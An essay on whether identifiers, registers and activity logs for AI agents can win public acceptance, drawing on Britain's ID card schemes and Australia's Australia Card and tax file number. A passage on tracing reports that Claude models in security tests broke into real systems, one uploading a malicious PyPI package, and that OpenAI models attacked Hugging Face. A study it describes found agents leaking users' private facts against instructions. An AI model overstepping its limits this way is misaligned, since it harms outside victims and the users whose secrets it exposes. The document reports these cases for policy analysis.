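# Public legitimacy of identity and tracking infrastructure for AI agents

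## What it means to identify, register and log an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions to carry out tasks, such as buying a ticket, filing a form or sending an email, with little step-by-step direction. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of the economic choices that personal agents make, describes how users already connect agents to their inboxes, calendars and financial accounts and let them book travel or choose insurance. Governments, standards bodies and companies now propose to give agents identifiers, enter them in registers and log what they do, which some supporters compare to putting number plates on cars. But most agents act for somebody, so a record of what an agent did can also reveal what its principal wanted, bought and worried about. State identity schemes for people have met resistance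 over such records for decades.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and regulation, note that an AI agent has no legal personhood and that its identity derives from a human or an organisation. There is usually also a provider, the company that runs the model (the research literature often says "deployer"). It is harder to define one agent than one person, because the same model may serve thousands of users at once and an agent can start sub-agents to do parts of a job. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, use the "instance" as the unit, which is roughly one user's session together with its history. An identifier for an instance doesn't name the user, but it is still tied to one person's task.

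### Marks, names and logs

"Identifying" an agent can mean several things, and proposals tend to run them together.

The least demanding form of identification is to mark an action as an agent's. A label on the request shows the airline or shop only that software is acting. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) allows for identifiers that do only this, and compares them to laws that require bots to disclose that they are bots.

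A further step is to give the agent its own agent identifier, a code or cryptographic key that lets a recipient tell it from other agents and recognise it when it returns. The identifier can be linked to other information, such as safety test results or a list of past incidents.

Naming the principal ties the agent to a legal person. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding and distinguish it from agent IDs. It involves authenticating the identity of a person or company, then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public. Under identity escrow, an intermediary could hold the name and release it when a legal case requires it, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines identity escrow for China's state identity layer.

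An activity log is a retained record of what an agent did, when, and with whom. It does not depend on any identifier, so a provider can log everything an agent does even if the agent shows none to outsiders.

Registration means entering an agent, and usually its principal, in a list that a state or private body keeps. This determines who holds the names, but how much a service such as an airline sees is a separate choice. A central register is a single database that holds the identity records of everyone in the scheme. A scheme doesn't need names at some of the points where designers use them. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can establish an agent's authority to do something without learning who granted it. The agent could present a verifiable credential, which is a digitally signed statement, such as "over 18" or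 "may make this purchase", that the recipient can check.

### One flight booking

Flanagan, who writes on digital identity, also offers a good test case, in which someone tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No party to the booking needs to know all of that, and how much each could learn depends on which of the four measures is in force.

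| Measure | Airline | Agent's provider | Registry | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the action | Software is making this booking | Nothing new | Nothing; no entry is necessary | At most, the volume of agent traffic |
| Naming the agent | This agent looked at the same route last week | Which account stands behind the code | Who issued the code; also where the agent went, if airlines must look it up each time | A code that it can order the provider to match to an account |
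| Naming the principal | Her name, even at airlines where she only compared fares | Her legal identity in place of a mere account | Which agents are hers | A direct route from an agent's action to her, if it can read the registry |
| Keeping a log | Its own part: route, dates, any request for assistance | The whole errand, with condition, budget and interview | Nothing, unless the rules send logs there | Whatever it can demand from those who hold logs |

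The provider's column changes least with policy. A provider runs the agent, so the instructions pass through its systems whether or not any scheme exists. The *Visibility* paper by Chan and colleagues points out that the provider may choose not to store them. A duty to log removes that choice, so information about the job interview that would otherwise have been discarded stays on a server.

The airline needs a name to issue a ticket anyway, so disclosing the principal's name mainly reduces privacy during the search beforehand. The airline may also learn other private details about the traveller without any identifier. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents picked up a private fact on one website and then completed a task on another, under an instruction not to tell any website about the user's personal details. The second site always offered a neutral option that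 did the job equally well. Across 9,760 sessions with six models, agents that held a secret revealed it through their choice of option in 61.1% of cases. For example, an agent that had just read about a user's trade union membership would register the user for an event through the union. The test pages contained an option to match each secret, so the figure applies only when a site offers such an option, and it doesn't show how often real sites do. A rule that requires only a bare mark would not stop the traveller's agent from revealing her condition by clicking on the fare for passengers who have it.

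A stable identifier adds linkability, the degree to which somebody can recognise separate actions as coming from the same agent or person. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure its effect in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* They invented 1,000 user profiles with 17 attributes each and had agents carry out travel, health, shopping and career tasks for these users with real online tools. They then gave other AI models the resulting records, without the conversations, to see how much of each profile the models could recover. Guessing without a record got 17.97% of the attributes right. The record of one task raised this to 26.25%, and the linked records of all four tasks raised it to 32.77%. Linking therefore increased the gain over guessing from about 8 percentage points to about 15. These gains are modest and come from synthetic users, and the models almost never recovered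 specific identifiers (35 correct out of 16,000), but a real person's agent would leave records of far more than four tasks. The content sent to and returned by the tools also revealed much more than the order of the calls and the metadata about servers and tools, which suggests that what a log retains matters as much as whether there is one.

### The case for identification

Supporters of identifying agents start from liability. If an agent overspends its budget or buys the wrong thing, somebody has to bear the loss, and Flanagan considers this perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal, as know-your-customer rules in banking tie payments to identifiable people. Thick identity distinguishes agents from one another as lasting units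 with stable goals, so that the law can sanction an agent directly, for instance by taking assets under its control. The paper argues that human liability alone will fall short, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews. Thick identity has a drawback that thin identity can partly avoid, which is that when an agent persists long enough to have a reputation, anyone can link its actions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, want agents registered to identified legal persons for a related reason. They argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act but cannot establish who answers for it in law, a problem they call the legal attribution gap.

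Much of the rest of the case for agent IDs concerns fraud and faulty agents. In one scenario from *IDs for AI Systems*, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several providers, and each makes scam calls. If every sub-agent's ID points back to the original agent, the police can trace the calls to the user. In another, a malfunctioning agent floods websites with junk, and the sites report the same ID to the provider, which shuts the agent down. The proposal draws on aircraft tail numbers and the serial numbers used in product recalls. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that tracing internet addresses might lead to the same scammer, though more slowly, and that a scammer could pick a provider that issues no IDs.

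A recent, well-documented example of tracing is an assessment published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It covers four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Another attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had acted recklessly to complete the task, but it found no attempt at concealment.

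Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations the company had been able to reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, and a fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million turned up nothing else as serious. Anthropic therefore traced the incidents from its own logs to the victims. An identifier on the traffic would have told a victim who noticed the intrusion whom to contact, but only if the test environment had attached one, and this environment was not even cut off from the internet as intended. The episode is a better argument for logs kept by providers than for public registers, and because the incidents arose in tests, the logs that exposed them recorded no customer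 activity.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same observation that victims see the harm and providers hold the account records, but nothing connects the two quickly. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, each company separately noticed something wrong, and the source became clear only when their investigations met. The paper proposes that an authorised body plant a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then ask the provider to search a short stretch of its logs for that phrase. This method doesn't require universal registration, but it does need providers to keep logs tied to accounts, and it cannot trace agents that people run entirely on their own machines.

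### Where the proposals came from, and what their authors conceded

Much of the vocabulary comes from three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Visibility into AI Agents* set out identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs in January 2024. *IDs for AI Systems* followed in June with a design for the identifiers. It recommended only limited experiments, in settings such as large payments and contact with humans, and said services should stay open to agents without an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* added identity binding in 2025. The idea of identifying agents has since spread more widely than the caution in these recommendations. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had described infrastructure for identifying agents as increasingly important, and *Accountable yet Anonymous AI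 Agents* had found that leading vendors of identity software treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement.

The *Visibility* paper grants that if agents stand in for people in many activities, information about agents "might be tantamount to information about the users", and that agents may be easier to watch than people because providers act as intermediaries. The paper on IDs warns that governments could force providers to reveal users, and that outsiders could track an ID across services as cookies track people across websites. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity can endanger people's safety and hinder whistleblowing, and conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that accountability logs may themselves amount to surveillance.

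Chan and his co-authors also expected that once IDs existed, there would be pressure to attach more information to them. This can lead to function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond those that justified its introduction. In an example from an AI Now Institute essay, a system that controls workers' access to a site may end up tracking their attendance. *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and for that reason open to dispute. For example, an identifier that airlines adopt to prevent fraud could later help them set prices, or help a tax office check incomes, without the public ever having a clear moment to object.

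They also worry about de facto compulsion, where a scheme is voluntary in law but people need it in practice for work, benefits, banking or travel. The *Visibility* paper notes that if useful services accept only agents from certified providers, users will face strong pressure to choose those providers, however invasive their logging. People who run their own agents could be locked out. The traveller could book by hand, as long as airlines keep their websites and phone lines usable for humans. That alternative is worth little to the people Flanagan mentions who may need an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate.

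### Public legitimacy

A scheme has public legitimacy when the people subject to it accept it as rightful. Legality does not guarantee this, since a parliament can pass a registration law and the courts can uphold it while much of the public regards it as an imposition. When a scheme is compulsory in practice, high enrolment is weak evidence of consent, because the figures do not separate people who trust the scheme from people who joined because they could not otherwise buy a ticket. Better evidence comes from cases where people can refuse without serious hardship, and from how they vote or protest when they get the chance. Even where people can refuse, low uptake is ambiguous, since it may only mean that a scheme is not much use.

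Agents complicate the matter because the same person can use an agent and also be affected by other people's. The traveller may want her own agent to remain unnamed, but when somebody else's agent calls her with a scam, she will want the police to find its owner. If a survey asks her whether AI agents should be identifiable, her answer will depend on which of these situations she has in mind. Unless the survey asks about marks, names and logs separately, she may endorse a label on a phone call and be counted as supporting a register.

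## Britain: identity cards repealed in 2010, digital ID dropped in 2026

Britain has twice this century planned a national identity credential, and each time an incoming government cancelled it before most people had one. Tony Blair's Labour government passed an identity card law in 2006, and a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats repealed it in 2010. Labour prime minister Keir Starmer announced a digital ID in September 2025, and his successor, Andy Burnham, dropped it in July 2026. Blair's scheme is more relevant to AI agents because the database behind the cards could record each time somebody checked a person's entry.

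### The register and its record of checks

The *Identity Cards Act 2006* required the government to set up a central National Identity Register, open to UK residents aged 16 or over. Each entry would have its own number. Schedule 1 of the Act, as first passed, listed what an entry could hold, including past and present names, every address at home or abroad, fingerprints, immigration status, and the numbers of the person's passports and driving licence. The last item was a record of every time officials had provided information from the entry, who had received it, and "other particulars". The Home Office's commentary calls this record the "audit log".

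With a new customer's consent, a bank could ask the Home Office whether the fingerprint she had just given matched the one in the register. The Home Office would answer yes or no, and the bank's name and the date could then be added to her entry. If a clerk only looked at her card, the check would not be recorded, because no information would have come from the register. Regulations could also make some public services conditional on an identity check, so over a few years her entry might show when she changed banks, applied for a service or moved to another part of the country.

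The log was partly a safeguard. The Act allowed officials to record checks that a person had consented to, and section 3 required them to record disclosures made without her consent. She could then request her own entry under data protection law and see who had looked at it. The Act also made it unlawful for someone else, such as an employer, to demand that she obtain her entry and hand it over. But the log also showed where she had had to prove her identity, so the Act had to settle who else could read it.

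| Who wanted information | Ordinary details, such as name and address | The log of past checks |
|---|---|---|
| A bank or other business | With the person's consent | Not available |
| A public service that had to check identity | Where regulations allowed it | Not available |
| Police, the tax authority and certain departments | Without consent, for purposes such as detecting crime | Only to prevent or detect serious crime |
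| MI5, MI6, GCHQ and the Serious Organised Crime Agency | Without consent, for purposes connected with their functions | On the same terms |
| The person herself | By a data protection request | By a data protection request |

The Home Office's commentary on section 18 describes the serious crime test as "a higher threshold" for the log than for static details such as an address. But the definition of serious crime was broad enough to cover any offence that a large number of people committed in pursuit of a common purpose, which could include an unlawful mass protest. The intelligence agencies didn't have to meet the test. The Act created a National Identity Scheme Commissioner to oversee the scheme, but had the existing Intelligence Services Commissioner oversee disclosures to MI5, MI6 and GCHQ instead.

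The register's log would have recorded less than an AI agent's log can. It would have held recipients and dates, and perhaps a little more, and would have grown only when somebody made a formal check. An agent's provider can keep the instructions themselves and log every action. People who objected to the register's log would therefore have more to object to in a full agent log. The register was worse in one respect, because it would have put everybody's log in one place, under their legal names and held by the state. Providers' logs are scattered among companies, though much of that difference would disappear if providers had to send their logs to a public register or file them under verified names.

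The Act did not oblige anyone to carry a card, and in most cases businesses could not insist on one unless they also accepted reasonable alternatives. Pressure to enrol would have come through passports. According to the Home Office's *Identity Cards Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006), ministers intended to "designate" the passport, after which anyone applying for one would also have to apply for an entry in the register. Until January 2010 applicants could turn down the card, but not the entry. This is de facto compulsion, since a person could stay out of the register only by giving up foreign travel. Cardholders also had to report changes in their details or face a penalty of up to £1,000. Once people were applying for cards, openDemocracy reported that officials were also collecting applicants' National Insurance numbers, and that the passport rule was due to start the following year.

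### What the cards were for

Ministers opened a consultation on "entitlement cards" and identity fraud in July 2002. People reacted badly to the name, so the government went back to "identity cards". In November 2003 it announced that it would build the base for a compulsory scheme. A first bill ran out of time before the 2005 election, and a very similar one became law in March 2006. By then the scheme's purposes included national security, crime, immigration control, illegal working and efficient public services.

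Government research during the first consultation on identity cards found 79% of people in favour and 13% against. This was before the draft bill of April 2004, so respondents judged the idea of a card without seeing the terms of the register.

Supporters had a reasonable practical case. People already had to prove who they were to banks, employers and public offices, and one reliable card would make this easier and impersonation harder. Fingerprints would help identify people who changed their names. In the Explanatory Notes' example, the register would reveal the earlier case of a failed asylum seeker who applied again under a new identity. 4NI's *Blair defends ID card plans* (2005) reported that Blair called the cards "an idea whose time had come". The Home Office could point to legal limits when critics feared that the register would expand. For instance, officials could not add criminal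 records without a new Act of Parliament.

In *ID Cards* (June 2010), the Liberal Democrat MP Lynne Featherstone disputed the security argument for identity cards. She pointed out that the terrorists behind the September 11 and Madrid attacks had carried valid identity documents. She also argued that the police mostly have trouble catching criminals, not identifying the people they have arrested, and that knowing who somebody is doesn't reveal how they will behave. Her argument is strongest against the claim that identity cards prevent attacks. It is much weaker against the case for using them to tackle benefit fraud or illegal working, which people often commit by using a false name.

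In August 2006, MPs on the House of Commons science and technology committee called it "highly regrettable" that the emphasis among the scheme's aims had changed, and said this had left the public and industry uncertain. The Home Office answered in *The Government Reply to the Sixth Report from the House of Commons* (2006) that neither the basic intention nor the statutory purposes had changed. Both accounts can be true, because a law with five broad purposes lets ministers stress terrorism one year and illegal working the next without amending it. Open Rights Group's *Identity cards* quotes a Commons motion of February 2007 that welcomed the cards as a weapon against immigration abuse, illegal working, identity fraud and crime. It is hard to say what evidence would have shown such a scheme to be failing, because its supporters could respond to a weak result on one aim by pointing to the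 others.

There were also early signs of function creep. In January 2006 a minister, Baroness Scotland, assured the House of Lords that the law in effect ruled out adding health records to the register. Out-Law News, a legal news service, later covered a newspaper report that the Home Office wanted cardholders to put health information such as allergies and blood group on their cards. This would have been voluntary, and the details would have been on the card rather than in the register, so the proposal didn't strictly break the assurance. But it would have given a medical use to a card that Parliament had approved for proving identity.

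### The LSE's estimate and the Home Office's

On 27 June 2005, the day before an important Commons vote, the London School of Economics (LSE) published *The Identity Project*, an assessment of the bill. Its cost estimates drew most of the attention. According to Out-Law News' *LSE and Information Commissioner condemn ID card proposals*, the LSE expected the scheme to cost £10.6 billion if nothing went wrong and as much as £19.2 billion if a lot went wrong. The Home Office's figure was about £6 billion over ten years. If citizens bore the whole cost, a card and passport together would cost about £170 on the LSE's lowest estimate and £230 on its median estimate.

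The LSE's own figures differed largely because it was unclear how people and technology would behave. If biometrics stayed reliable for ten years, people would enrol once a decade, but otherwise everybody might have to return after five. People who used a card every day would probably lose it more often than a passport, and officials might have to chase those who put off enrolling. In the worst case, the LSE warned, a mass campaign of non-cooperation could put unbearable pressure on the system and raise its cost. The LSE therefore treated public legitimacy as a factor in the scheme's cost, which seems right, since a scheme that needs fingerprints from tens of millions of people depends on most of them turning up.

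Blair said the extra cost to a citizen would be under £30. According to Commons Hansard for 13 February 2006, the Home Office estimated that passports and identity cards would together cost £584 million a year to run, mostly covered by fees, and considered £30 affordable for a card on its own. Ten years at that rate comes to about £5.8 billion. A news report from that August, *MPs warn ID card plans face issues of public trust*, noted that the £584 million left out start-up and technology costs, and that the committee of MPs was "sceptical" of the government's estimates. The figure also included passports, which the state would have issued anyway. The two totals therefore don't measure quite the same thing, and part of the dispute was about which costs to count.

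ITPro's *Home Office releases ID cards report* reported that a later official estimate raised the ten-year cost of providing cards to residents from £4,770 million to £4,995 million and cut the set-up cost from £280 million to £245 million. Parliament repealed the Act while the scheme was still far smaller than planned, so nobody found out whose estimate was more accurate. The LSE's figures gave opponents an argument that worked on people who were indifferent to privacy.

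The report's other criticism has held up better. It called the plans "too complex, technically unsafe, overly prescriptive" and lacking in public trust, but it also proposed a less intrusive design, and Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the LSE, said it was not an argument for or against identity cards. Richard Thomas, the Information Commissioner and the country's data protection regulator, made a similar argument the same day. He saw little reason to keep all of a person's details in a central register once officials had verified her identity and issued a card to prove it. He objected in particular to the data trail that identity checks would leave, and said the government should help people identify themselves instead of increasing its own power to "record what its citizens do in their lives". In *Identity cards*, the Labour MP Lynne Jones argued that passports and cards could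 carry biometrics on a chip without a central database, and noted that European data protection authorities preferred this because central storage made misuse more likely. These critics objected to the register and the record of checks, not to identification itself.

### Opposition and repeal

Opponents had some success in Parliament but did not stop the bill. EDRi's *Heated debate on ID cards in the UK* (2005) reports that the government won the vote of 28 June 2005 by 31, half its usual majority. JUSTICE's *Identity cards bill* lists the briefings that the legal reform organisation supplied at successive stages of the bill. The best-known campaign was NO2ID, a coalition with supporters across the political parties whose single issue was what it called the database state. In 2005 more than 10,000 people signed its national coordinator's online pledge to refuse to register and to give £10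 each to a legal defence fund. The pledge was aimed at the weakness the LSE had identified, because even a small group of determined refusers could make enrolment slow and expensive. Campaigners also made good use of official criticism. Open Rights Group's *ID card*, for instance, picks out passages from the science and technology committee's report and observes that they matched what NO2ID had been saying.

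In October 2007 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, lost two discs in the post. They held the child benefit records of about 25 million people, nearly half the population, and the government told Parliament about the loss the following month. The discs had nothing to do with identity cards, but critics had been warning that intruders might break into a central register, and ordinary staff had now exposed a government database by copying it and posting it. The loss made it much harder for ministers to ask people to trust that a large government database would be safe. The government nevertheless continued with the scheme, and cards went on sale.

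The May 2010 election brought in a coalition whose two parties both opposed the cards, though the Conservatives had earlier voted for them. Parliament passed the *Identity Documents Act 2010* on 21 December. The Act cancelled every card after a month and gave the government two months to destroy all the information in the register. Ministers also had to write to each cardholder at the address held in the register. According to the government's *Queen's Speech* briefing on the bill, cardholders would get no refund.

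Several parts of the scheme survived its repeal. The 2010 Act kept the offences of possessing false identity documents and the power to check passport applications against information from other departments and credit reference agencies. Officials must normally destroy that information within 28 days of issuing the passport, the kind of limit critics had wanted for the register. Identity cards for people from outside the European Economic Area would also continue, according to UK Parliament's summary of the bill. A NO2ID supporter complained about this in a comment under Featherstone's article and expected to be supporting the campaign for a long time. The repeal ended the cards for British citizens but not for a large group of foreign residents, who could not vote in general elections unless they came from Ireland or the Commonwealth.

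### Starmer's digital ID

Fifteen years later, in September 2025, Starmer proposed a digital credential for people's phones as a way to curb illegal migration and promised it by 2029, according to AFP's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). Holding one would not have been mandatory in general, but people would have needed it to prove their right to work.

Supporters said that digital ID would make illegal employment harder and government services easier to use. Critics saw it as the start of a surveillance system, and ministers replied that nobody would have to carry the ID or show it on demand. The 2006 Act had also ruled out compulsory carrying, but this had not reassured people, because they objected to the records that checks would create and to the things they could not do without an ID.

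Public support for digital ID cards fell quickly. In June 2025, the research group More in Common found 53% in favour and 19% against. Just after the announcement, it found 31% in favour and 45% against. People evidently liked the general idea better than the actual plan, but the poll can't separate their reasons, because they heard about compulsion, migration control and Starmer's backing all at once. Nearly 3 million people signed a petition against the scheme on Parliament's website, the second-largest total on record according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). The petition didn't measure the balance of opinion, since it left out the views of people who didn't sign, but it did show that many people objected strongly enough to act, which MPs tend to notice.

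The government then backed away from making the ID obligatory for work. This met the main objection but weakened the main argument for the scheme. Employers already had to check that new staff had the right to work, and could do so digitally. An optional ID only added another way to make this check, so employers who were skipping it had no new reason to comply.

Meanwhile, the property sector abandoned its own private digital identity project in June 2026. *Property sector plans for digital ID collapse over government policy concerns* (Glick, 2026) attributes the decision to uncertainty about official policy and a lack of benefit to consumers.

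On 18 July 2026, two days before Burnham took office, his spokesperson said that he would scrap the digital ID programme, which Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026) called the government's "troubled plans". The reason given was that the time and money should go where people needed them most, such as on the cost of living. The programme was estimated to cost £1.8 billion over three years, and the new government promised to put the savings towards a tax cut on household electricity bills. However, SC Media notes doubts about whether the £1.8 billion had ever been fully allocated, and if it had not, some of those savings would not be available.

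Right-to-work checks stayed mandatory for all employers, and Burnham's team promised to keep cracking down on illegal working. GOV.UK One Login, the government's online sign-in for its own services, also continued. It predated Starmer's announcement, and people use it because they want to renew or claim something, which may be why it never became the focus of a campaign on this scale. Cooperation with the European Union had not produced an obvious substitute. Niestadt (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in March, describes continued contact on digital policy but notes that the joint statement from the first EU–UK summit in May 2025 did not explicitly mention the subject.

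### What ended each scheme

The main objection to Blair's scheme was to the register. Thomas, Jones and the LSE could all have accepted some form of card, and when the coalition repealed the Act, it stopped issuing cards and also ordered the data destroyed. That order is limited evidence of public concern, since few people had enrolled and little was lost by deleting their entries. But a legal deadline for destroying the data would have been unnecessary if the data had not worried people. Compulsion mattered too, though mostly as a prospect, because the scheme ended before the passport rule could bring in most of the population.

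The scheme survived the narrow vote in 2005, the committee's criticism in 2006 and the lost discs in 2007, and ended only after a change of government. Campaigners had got both parties in the new government to commit to repeal before they won power. The cost of the cards helped campaigners build that alliance, because voters could oppose the cards as a waste of money without holding any view on surveillance.

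Starmer's plan never produced a working register, so people could react only to what he said about it. Compulsion is the most likely cause of the early opposition. The petition grew against a plan that would have barred people from work without an ID, and AFP attributes the "strong opposition" partly to a long national resistance to identity cards. Making the ID optional may have failed to save the plan because it left nothing worth defending, more than because it came too late to win people back. Starmer had presented the ID as a measure against illegal working, and existing checks served that purpose better than an optional ID. If he had introduced it as an easier way to deal with government, a voluntary version would still have had a point.

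Cost was the official reason for the cancellation, but it is the least convincing as a full explanation. The sum was small for government spending and may never have been set aside. Citing cost let Burnham drop an unpopular policy without saying that his own party had been wrong about privacy or migration. The change of leader made the cancellation possible, much as the change of government had in 2010. Starmer was by then one of the most unpopular prime ministers in decades, and Burnham, his successor, had little to gain from finishing the project.

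Both schemes were also easy to cancel because hardly anybody relied on them. In 2010 the government could void every card with a month's notice, and in 2026 the digital ID had no users. Employers, officials or the public were already using the parts that lasted, such as passport checks, right-to-work checks and online sign-in, for specific purposes.

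## Australia: a national card defeated, a voluntary digital ID enacted

Both British schemes ended after a change of government. In Australia, the government that proposed a national card dropped it within three months of winning an election it had called over the card. It turned instead to an existing tax number, which Parliament strengthened under strict limits and soon extended well beyond tax. By the time Australia legislated for a digital ID in 2024, the public had rejected a broad scheme and accepted a narrow one that later grew.

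### The Australia Card

Roger Clarke (1987), in *Just Another Piece of Plastic for your Wallet*, traces the idea of a national card to a tax lobbyist who apparently suggested it to Bob Hawke, the Labor prime minister, in March 1985. Hawke's government wanted the card to curb tax evasion, and soon welfare fraud and illegal immigration as well. Clarke, a computing consultant, opposed the scheme, and his account is partisan, but it draws on the government's planning papers.

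Everyone, including babies, would have needed a card. The Health Insurance Commission, which ran Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, planned to build a central register by comparing Medicare's records with more than two dozen databases from nine agencies, and then to interview and photograph people. People would have had to show the card to start a job, claim benefits or open a bank account, and employers and banks would have reported payments to the Tax Office under the card's number. Clerks at more than 400 locations could have looked up any entry in the register.

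Clarke doubted that the scheme would catch many cheats. The Department of Social Security had testified that most welfare overpayment and fraud came from people misunderstanding or misstating their circumstances, which a card would not reveal, and the government reluctantly accepted an estimate of zero welfare savings. It also expected $1.3 billion from immigration control over ten years, but that estimate depended on officials promptly finding and removing all 60,000 illegal immigrants at no cost. Clarke agreed that people were under-reporting interest on their savings, but thought the Tax Office could address this with much narrower powers.

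He also found that the Health Insurance Commission had considered introducing the scheme through function creep. In May 1985 it suggested starting with less sensitive data and adding more later, "when public acceptance may be forthcoming more readily". Agencies were already asking for more uses, and the Cabinet considered 37 of them in one day.

Early polls showed strong support for the card, but they typically described it as a response to tax evasion, welfare fraud and immigration problems before asking whether people favoured it. Even then, 25–30% said no. Clarke puts opinion in late 1986 at about 60% for and 30% against, and says these figures had roughly reversed by September 1987. Simon Davies, who led the campaign against the card, later argued in the Australian Privacy Foundation's *The Loose Cannon* that people first think about the card itself, which looks convenient, and only later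 about the system behind it. Support for Britain's digital ID also fell once there was a plan to judge. But Australia also had an energetic campaign against the card, so the polls can't show how much people changed their minds by learning the details.

### An election won and a bill lost

Labor had no majority in the Senate, which rejected the bill in December 1986 and again on 2 April 1987. Under section 57 of the constitution, a second rejection allowed the prime minister to seek an election for all seats in both houses. If the Senate rejected the bill a third time after the election, the two houses could vote on it together, and Labor would have had a majority in that vote.

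This procedure made compromise harder. Carney explains in *Section 57 of the Constitution*, a 1989 legal analysis, that the bill had to stay identical throughout, apart from changes the Senate had made or agreed to. The health minister, Neal Blewett, announced in February 1987 that he would clarify the bill's privacy safeguards, but he brought it back in March without those changes.

Labor won the election on 11 July. Hawke then claimed a mandate for the card, but his main campaign speech had given it less than two lines and the parties had fought mostly over the economy. Some Labor supporters also opposed the card despite voting for the party. Clarke notes that civil liberties groups had held back during the campaign because many of their members wanted Labor to win.

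Four days before the vote, half a dozen people had turned up to a rally against the card in Sydney. According to the Australian Privacy Foundation, Davies, then a journalist, recruited a much more prominent group over the next few weeks. The group's launch on 31 August featured the cricketer Greg Chappell, the rock musician Peter Garrett, the broadcaster Alan Jones, the national president of the Australian Medical Association and the leader of the Australian Democrats, a small party with seats in the Senate. The members' politics ranged from staunchly conservative to communist. Hawke called them "a funny collection of people", but their range of views made it hard to dismiss them as a front for the opposition.

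Between 3 and 15 September, *The Australian* received 526 letters about the card, 475 of them against it and 25 in favour. Between 20,000 and 30,000 people marched in Perth on 23 September. The Labor cabinet in New South Wales, which faced an election within six months, disapproved of the scheme, and three other state governments refused to supply the birth, death and marriage records it needed.

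On the day of the Perth march, the opposition leader, John Howard, announced that the bill had a fatal flaw. Clauses 40 to 54, which set out when people had to show the card, would come into force only on dates fixed by regulation. The Senate could disallow regulations, and a joint sitting could not overrule it. The government could therefore pass the Act and still be unable to make anyone use the card. Ewart Smith, a retired public servant, had noticed the problem and told an opposition senator. On 6 October Hawke told Parliament that he would not proceed.

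The flaw probably made a difference, since newspapers on the morning of 23 September still expected the bill to pass in early 1988. The Privacy Foundation, however, regards it as a face-saving excuse for a government that was already looking for a way out. The government could have corrected the bill and started again, and without the protests it might well have tried. But it would have had to get the bill past the Senate a second time, with the public now against it and Labor members in marginal seats worried about losing them.

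### The tax file number

A parliamentary committee had recommended against the card in 1986 but supported a better tax number. The Tax Office had used tax file numbers since the 1930s to match returns to its own records, and did not ask for proof of identity before issuing one. In May 1988 the Treasurer, Paul Keating, announced that people would quote the number to employers and banks, so that the Tax Office could check their returns against the income those employers and banks reported.

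Nobody had to quote a tax file number, but those who didn't would be taxed at the top rate. Keating said in a press release that the measures were "designed solely to help reduce tax evasion". According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulation of Tax File Numbers*, Parliament made it an offence to ask for someone's number in unauthorised circumstances. It also passed a Privacy Act, and binding guidelines later barred using the number as a national identification scheme. The opposition parties supported the proposal after negotiating changes.

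The limits on the tax file number (TFN) began to weaken almost immediately. *The Tax File Number Scheme* (Clarke, 1991) traces the number's spread up to August 1990. The sources for the later steps are the Law Reform Commission, an April 1999 report by the national audit office (ANAO), and *Privacy Commissioner backs TFN matching* (Taylor, 2010).

| Date | Extension |
|---|---|
| December 1988 | The original law covers wages and investments, but legal definitions also bring in student payments, student fee debts and child support |
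| Late 1989 | People must quote a number to receive unemployment or sickness benefits |
| February 1990 | The government announces the same rule for more social security claimants, to apply by October |
| August 1990 | The government adds the remaining social security payments, including age pensions, as well as veterans' payments, student assistance and help for first-time home owners, and announces data matching between agencies |
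| 1991 | The number becomes necessary for any federal income support |
| 1993–1997 | New laws extend its use in superannuation, the retirement savings system |
| January 2010 | Superannuation funds get substantial clearance to use it to consolidate people's accounts |

The *Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act*, dated 23 January 1991, authorised the matching. Clarke's *The sad tale of the parallel data-matching program* (1994) describes how it worked. Welfare and other agencies sent their records to a unit in the Department of Social Security, which extracted the tax file numbers and passed them to the Tax Office. The Tax Office sent back the identity and income details attached to each number for comparison. The department thus became a hub for other agencies' data, much as the Health Insurance Commission would have been under the Australia Card.

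Part of the original limit was weak because the law defined "taxation law" as any Act that the Commissioner of Taxation administered, whatever its subject. The number was extended to child support only because the Tax Office collected it. Parliament could also declare an unrelated Act to be a taxation law in a line that few members would notice, as it did with student fees. A law on AI agents that restricted a register to "safety purposes" would have the same weakness if it defined those purposes as whatever the safety regulator administered.

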